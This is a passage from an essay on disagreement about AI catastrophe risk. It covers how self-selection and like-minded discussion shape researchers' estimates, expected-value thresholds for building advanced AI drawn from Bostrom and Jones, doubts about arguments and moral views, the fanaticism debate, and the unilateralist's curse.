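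Neither survey compared academics' estimates of the chance of extinction with those of people in industry. AI Impacts did, and found the same median for both groups in 2023. But most people in industry do not work at frontier companies, and those with the most valuable shares may differ from the rest. Most of the participants Field and colleagues interviewed feared automated AI research, and the company researchers saw a clearer path to it than the academics did, so it is hard to argue that companies pay their researchers to play down the danger.

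### How sorting alone can divide a field

Researchers choose their jobs partly according to what they already believe, and this can produce large differences between groups even if nobody is biased or ever changes their mind. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 700 put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 200 put it at 15% and 100 put it at 50%. The more worried they are, the more likely they are to take a job in AI safety and the less likely to join a team that makes AI more capable.

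| Estimate of catastrophe | Researchers | Join safety work | Join capability teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 7 (1%) | 210 (30%) |
| 15% | 200 | 10 (5%) | 30 (15%) |
| 50% | 100 | 30 (30%) | 5 (5%) |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 47 | 245 |
| **Mean estimate** | 9.4% | 35.4% | 4.6% |

The mean for the safety researchers is

(7 × 2% + 10 × 15% + 30 × 50%) / 47 ≈ 35.4%.

This is almost four times the mean for all researchers and almost eight times the mean for the capability teams. The medians differ even more, because 30 of the 47 safety researchers give a probability of 50%, while the typical researcher gives 2%. A journalist who interviewed experts at a safety conference could accurately report that they see roughly an even chance of catastrophe, and one who interviewed experts on a capability team could accurately report that they see hardly any.

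The example shows that agreement among the safety researchers adds little to their original reasons, since they work together partly because they agree. It doesn't show that they are wrong. The 100 who started at 50% may have thought harder than the others, or they may just be anxious people. The same caution applies to the median of 25% at the 2026 summit on existential security, and to low concern on a team whose work would repel anyone who was very worried. Sorting also continues after people are hired. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the average level of worry among its staff presumably fell a little.

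Field and colleagues found some signs of self-selection. Company participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the leading AI companies. A professor from China said that people there think an intelligence explosion is years away and that Chinese companies mainly want to make money from AI. Several participants reported similar scepticism in Germany and Britain. With only 25 interviews, this evidence is anecdotal. But if believers from many countries move to the same few companies, the universities they leave will become more sceptical without anyone there learning anything new.

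People may also choose where to work based on their moral views. Two researchers might both put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, but one thinks it is wrong for anyone to build superintelligence, and the other thinks a careful company should build it before a careless one does. Only the second is likely to apply to a company that talks openly about the danger and builds powerful AI anyway. Such a company could have many very worried employees and hardly any who think its work is wrong. To its employees, it might look as if everyone who understands the danger agrees that building is justified.

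Researchers could test whether worried people choose safety work or become worried after they start by asking students for their estimates of AI risk before they choose a job, then asking again a few years later. If those who went into safety were already more worried as students, self-selection would explain at least part of the gap. If the groups began with similar estimates and later diverged, something about the work or the people around them must have changed their minds.

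### Talking with people who agree

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 citizens in Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, discussed the same issues in separate groups. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

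Members of each group also came to hold more similar views. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that this happened even when people gave their opinions anonymously, so they were not simply saying what the others wanted to hear.

A simple model can explain both changes. Suppose that each of six colleagues knows four arguments for worrying about AI and one against, and that no two of them know the same argument. Before they talk, each knows three more arguments for worry than against. Afterwards, everyone knows all 24 arguments for worry and all six against, a difference of 18. They become surer because this difference has grown, and they agree because they now know the same arguments. Becoming somewhat surer is reasonable, since each has learned new arguments. They make a mistake if they forget that six sceptics would have ended up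 with 24 arguments against worrying and six for.

The study was small, and it had no mixed groups, so it can't show that mixing people would have made them more moderate. It also dealt with political issues on which the participants had already taken sides. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, by contrast, few participants changed their minds, even though the first discussions kept superforecasters and experts apart. The prizes may be part of the reason, or participants may not have paid much attention to anonymous teammates.

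The closest evidence about AI comes from the Harvard event, where the audience arrived already very worried. People listened to Soares for 13 minutes, heard a moderator question him for about 35 minutes, and then asked their own questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer rose from the band around 50% to the band around 70%. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%.

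The people who knew least about the subject shifted their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to mean much. The study doesn't directly test the Colorado result, because the like-minded audience heard a persuasive talk rather than discussing the subject among themselves. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left unpersuaded. Still, the study suggests that an hour of mostly one-sided argument, with objections from the moderator, can make newcomers both more worried and more certain.

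Researchers at AI companies talk with like-minded colleagues for years rather than for one evening. People interviewed by Field and colleagues generally said that their own colleagues shared their views. Reading habits may add to this agreement. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another and cite fewer papers without such funding. Citations don't measure opinions about risk, though, and the pattern might only mean that companies can afford experiments that universities can't.

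Companies also differ from the Colorado groups in ways that should limit the effect. Their researchers get experimental results that can contradict what everyone expected, and the replies to Coxon's thread showed that employees of the same few companies disagree. An online forum has fewer such checks. Its members choose what to read, and those who tire of arguing with the majority can leave, so self-selection and discussion reinforce each other. The effect should be the same in a forum for people who mock fears about AI as in one for people who share them.

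### When a motive matters

Andreessen's investments in AI and Soares's sales of books about its dangers don't make their arguments any weaker, and readers can check the steps. Motives matter more when someone gives a bare estimate, such as 20% or 0.01%, because it has no steps to check and anyone who adopts it is relying on the speaker's judgment. Cochrane's results matter to doctors for the same reason, since doctors can read a company's trial report but can't see which other trials it decided not to run.

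It is also hard to tell which way a researcher's interests push her. An employee who warns about her company's technology may lower the value of her shares, raise it by making the technology sound powerful, or make herself famous. An explanation that fits whatever she says isn't evidence of bias. Showing bias requires a comparison, such as the one between participants who learned their role before reading the file and those who learned it afterwards.

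Some people speak against their financial interests. Piper's report on OpenAI described Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had refused to sign the agreement and expected to lose a large sum by refusing. A company researcher who says publicly that current methods will never produce AGI may also be lowering the value of her own shares. Accepting a financial loss is good evidence that a person is sincere and doesn't hold the view for money. It is much weaker evidence that the view is true, since people have also given away their savings because they were sure when the world would end.

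## How arguments lead from a probability to an extreme moral verdict

Even if every AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, they could still disagree about whether anyone should build advanced AI. To reach a verdict, each would also have to judge how much people would gain if AI went well, how much they would lose if it went badly, and how much risk anyone may impose on others for the sake of the gain.

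### The threshold

Let p be the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, G the gain if it goes well and L the loss if it goes badly, with both measured against a world in which nobody builds it. Building it brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so the expected value of building it is

(1 − p)G − pL.

This is positive only if

p < G / (G + L).

| How someone values the outcomes | Build only if p is below | Verdict if p is 10% |
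|---|---|---|
| Replacement by AI is no loss (L = 0) | 100% | Build |
| The loss equals the gain (L = G) | 50% | Build |
| The loss is 100 times the gain (L = 100G) | about 1% | Don't build |

Sutton, who would welcome AI successors, is close to the top row.

When a forecast of catastrophe is near 0 or 100%, the verdict depends less on a person's values. At LeCun's 0.01%, building AI is worthwhile unless the loss would be more than about 10,000 times the gain. At Yampolskiy's 99%, it isn't worthwhile unless the gain would be more than 99 times the loss. This helps explain why Andreessen and Yudkowsky each treat his own verdict as obvious. But the loss could plausibly be 10,000 times the gain if it includes everyone who would otherwise have lived.

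A verdict about how to stop other people from building AI depends on how far the action would lower p, as well as on p itself. Suppose the chance of extinction is 90% without a ban, and enforcing a ban carries a 1% chance of nuclear war. If the ban would cut the chance of extinction to 50%, almost anyone who adds up lives will support it. If other countries would build the system in secret anyway, and the ban would only cut the chance to 89.9%, the ban is worth the risk only if extinction is more than ten times as bad as the war.

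### Bostrom's two calculations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published two such calculations, and they support nearly opposite conclusions. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own. If each star could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settling there.

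Bostrom concluded that people who want the greatest total well-being should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, he calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, someone who could bring in the technology ten years sooner should refuse if the speedup added more than about one in 100 million to the risk of extinction.

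That argument compares building sooner with building later. If humanity never developed the technology to settle other stars, it would lose nearly all of those future lives too. Someone who reasons this way should therefore support a long delay but regard a permanent ban as a catastrophe if it kept humanity on Earth.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has roughly 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy as long as

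(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. In terms of the threshold, G is 1,360 years and L is 40. Yampolskiy has compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

The 97% threshold depends heavily on the size of the gain. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, G would be 20 and the threshold would be 33%.

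Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. If each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, his formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point another year's wait would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of the population would die in the meantime and miss the benefit. People should therefore wait about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and not at all if it starts at 10%.

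He doesn't present this as a policy. A badly designed pause could, for example, push the work into secret military programmes, while medical progress without superintelligence would reduce the harm of waiting. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. If he had to draw a practical conclusion, he would favour moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing before deploying it fully. In a preface to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse the effect on future generations, but left it for later work that may never get done.

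The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient accepts the risk of surgery for himself, but whoever launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, since the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. Even if a launch raised average life expectancy, that wouldn't show that a healthy 20-year-old must accept a 90% risk of death.

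### How much is more wealth worth?

In the simplest model in the economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones made up the risk for illustration. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so a 1% risk of death is as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption. That is less than the 10% they gain, so they should use the AI. If the risk were 2% a year, the equivalent loss would be 12%, and they should switch it off immediately.

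As people get richer, they value their lives more and extra money less, so they should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which in this model measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

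Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI or do without it. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total well-being without AI and U₁ is total well-being if AI succeeds. This equals G/(G + L), because people would gain G = U₁ − U₀ if AI succeeds and lose L = U₀ if it causes extinction.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth at once |
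|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% and expects AI to bring only faster growth should therefore adopt AI if her risk aversion is 1, but narrowly reject it if it is 2. If she also expects AI to halve the death rate, she should adopt it in either case. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 gains little even from infinite wealth, because her well-being from consumption has a fixed ceiling. That ceiling doesn't limit what she gains from living longer, so longer lives make a large difference.

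One of Jones's results seems to contradict Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). When Jones gives more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk falls if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. This is because lower mortality makes all future populations larger, and in the model a society that rejects AI never gets this benefit. Bostrom assumed that people could have the technology later. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered. So showing that AI is better than no AI is not enough to justify building it now if people could wait ten years and build it more safely.

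His paper, also published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), is not meant to settle whether to shut AI down. He points out that his model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and for them the acceptable risk would be lower.

### Doubt about the argument itself

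The p in these calculations usually comes from an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the assumption that her argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

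Take a pessimist whose argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe. He trusts the argument at 70%, and would put the chance at 10% if it failed. His overall estimate should be

0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 72%.

The optimist described earlier is 90% confident in her argument for 0.01%, so with the same fallback she ends up at about 1%. Allowing for error shrinks the gap between their odds from a factor of about a million to about 250. Their verdicts may change too. If someone thinks the loss would be 100 times the gain, the threshold is about 1%, so the optimist's estimate moves from far below it to almost exactly on it.

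Ord and colleagues developed the idea for particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that one collider had less than a two in a billion chance per year of starting a reaction that would turn the planet into "strange matter". If each of the roughly 30 steps in that calculation had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

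Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the physicists' argument when the collider had already been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

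An argument can contain mistakes in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in its arithmetic. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Arguments about superintelligence contain little arithmetic, so most of the doubt about them should concern their theories and models, such as the comparison between training an AI and evolution.

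The formula does not determine the fallback probability. If the optimist would still put the risk at 0.1% were her argument to fail, she ends up at about 0.02% instead of 1%. If the pessimist would fall back to 50% because he has other reasons for worry, he ends up at 84%. Ord and colleagues admit that for the colliders "we really have very little idea" what the fallback should be, and it is no easier to choose one for AI.

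### Doubt about which moral view is right

Even people who know all the facts can also be unsure about G and L because they doubt which moral view is correct. This is called moral uncertainty. Suppose a researcher puts the current risk at 10% and expects ten years of safety work to remove most of it. She is 80% confident that only people now alive matter, in which case Bostrom's 2026 calculation favours launching at once. She is 20% confident that future people matter just as much, in which case his 2003 calculation favours waiting.

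She launches if she acts on the view she thinks most likely to be right. But if she weighs each view by both her confidence in it and how much is at stake, she waits, because trillions of future lives outweigh a few billion shortened ones. She would wait even if her confidence in the second view were one in a thousand.

This weighing requires deciding how much extra years for living people count against lives that might never begin, and philosophers haven't agreed on an answer. It is even harder to include the view that nobody may impose such a risk without consent, however large the benefit. On that view the launch is forbidden, so there is no quantity to multiply by 20%.

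Weighing views by their stakes also strongly favors whichever view involves the largest numbers. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that people who are unsure how to treat tiny probabilities should act much as if fanaticism were true. An opponent can reply that multiplying small confidence by huge stakes is the method in dispute, so using it to choose between the views assumes the answer.

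### The dispute over fanaticism

"Fanaticism" here is a technical term for the claim that, for any guaranteed benefit and any chance above zero, however tiny, that chance of a large enough benefit is better than the guarantee. Hayden Wilkinson defends this claim in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020). In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research with an almost non-existent chance of enabling infinitely many happy lives in the far future. A fanatic funds the research even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

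One of Wilkinson's arguments uses small steps to reach a conclusion most people find absurd, that a tiny chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one for certain. Another tiny cut in the probability also seems worth accepting if enough extra lives are at stake, and then another. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, even though each trade seemed like an improvement. Wilkinson concedes that an opponent could refuse one of the trades.

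He thinks other arguments are harder to escape. If we avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on how much value the world can contain, the value of saving a billion people may depend on how many good lives there have already been, so a donor might have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. He also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

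Bradley Monton objects that each of us lives only once, so we can't count on having enough attempts for long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, and with that many attempts, long shots can succeed. That reply is less convincing when human survival is at stake, because humanity can't try again after going extinct.

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Jeffrey Sanford Russell criticises two of the main arguments for fanaticism. The first relies on the principle that the best choice shouldn't depend on unrelated events far away. The second, Wilkinson's, relies on a principle about how learning more should affect our choices. Russell finds that both principles are inconsistent with fanaticism when stated generally, although restricted versions support it. He concludes that all the consistent views are "very strange". Wilkinson has since defended the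 argument about Egypt in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Tarsney takes a middle position in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), on which reasonable people may differ about extreme risks but may not always be fanatical or always be anti-fanatical.

Refusing to accept a 5% chance of extinction doesn't make anyone a fanatic in this sense. As Huw Price notes in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The dispute matters more for drastic measures that would barely reduce the risk. If extinction is a million times as bad as a nuclear war, someone who just multiplies each outcome's probability by its badness should accept a 1% chance of that war to cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 million. Nobody can estimate a policy's effect that precisely, so she could justify almost any measure by guessing that it helps a little.

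### When any one of ten people can act

Even a careful person can reach the wrong verdict, and the danger grows when many people can act on their own. Suppose ten people each consider a drastic act that would in fact do more harm than good, such as releasing a powerful system or sabotaging a laboratory. Each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding in favour. The chance that at least one of them does so is

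1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that well-meaning people who each follow their own judgment will act more often than is best. If each of a hundred people independently had a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them would do so is over 99%. Auctions have a similar problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the first company to release a dangerous system is likely to be one that has underestimated the danger.

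The 40% depends on the ten people making their mistakes independently. If they have learned from each other and always make the same mistakes, the chance falls to 5%, but then none of them will notice the mistake. The same arithmetic can work against caution. If any of ten governments can block a good treaty, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that the treaty fails is again 40%.

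In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be reluctant to act alone. In the example, requiring one other person to agree independently would cut the chance of a harmful act from 40% to about 9%. A critic replies in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that history doesn't clearly support this principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Benjamin Lay would have been wrong to wait for his neighbours to agree before condemning slavery. But people were free to ignore Lay's attempts to persuade them, which they couldn't do with a superintelligence or a nuclear war.

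### When the evidence is strong

Someone who is nearly certain may object that if the evidence for catastrophe is overwhelming, 99% is the right estimate, and lowering it to seem reasonable is a mistake. Ord and colleagues agree that extreme probabilities can be justified. We can be almost sure that a particular lottery ticket will lose, for example, and several independent arguments for the same conclusion leave less room for error than one. If the pessimist had two independent arguments, each implying 99% and each with a 70% chance of being sound, the chance that both failed would be only 9%. If he again used 10% as his estimate in that case, his overall estimate would rise from 72% to about 91%.

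The arguments have to be independent, though. If both assume that training can't give an AI the aims its makers intend, they will both fail if that assumption is false, so the second adds little. The same is true for an optimist who has five reasons for calm that all assume AI will improve slowly.

Strong evidence for a forecast is also not enough to justify acting alone. Someone who believes catastrophe is 99% likely can say so publicly and refuse to work on AI, while still making any decision about airstrikes or sabotage jointly with others. If her evidence is as strong as she thinks, she should be able to convince at least some well-informed people who didn't already agree with her. There may be no time for that in a real emergency, but people who mistakenly believe they are in one also think there is no time.
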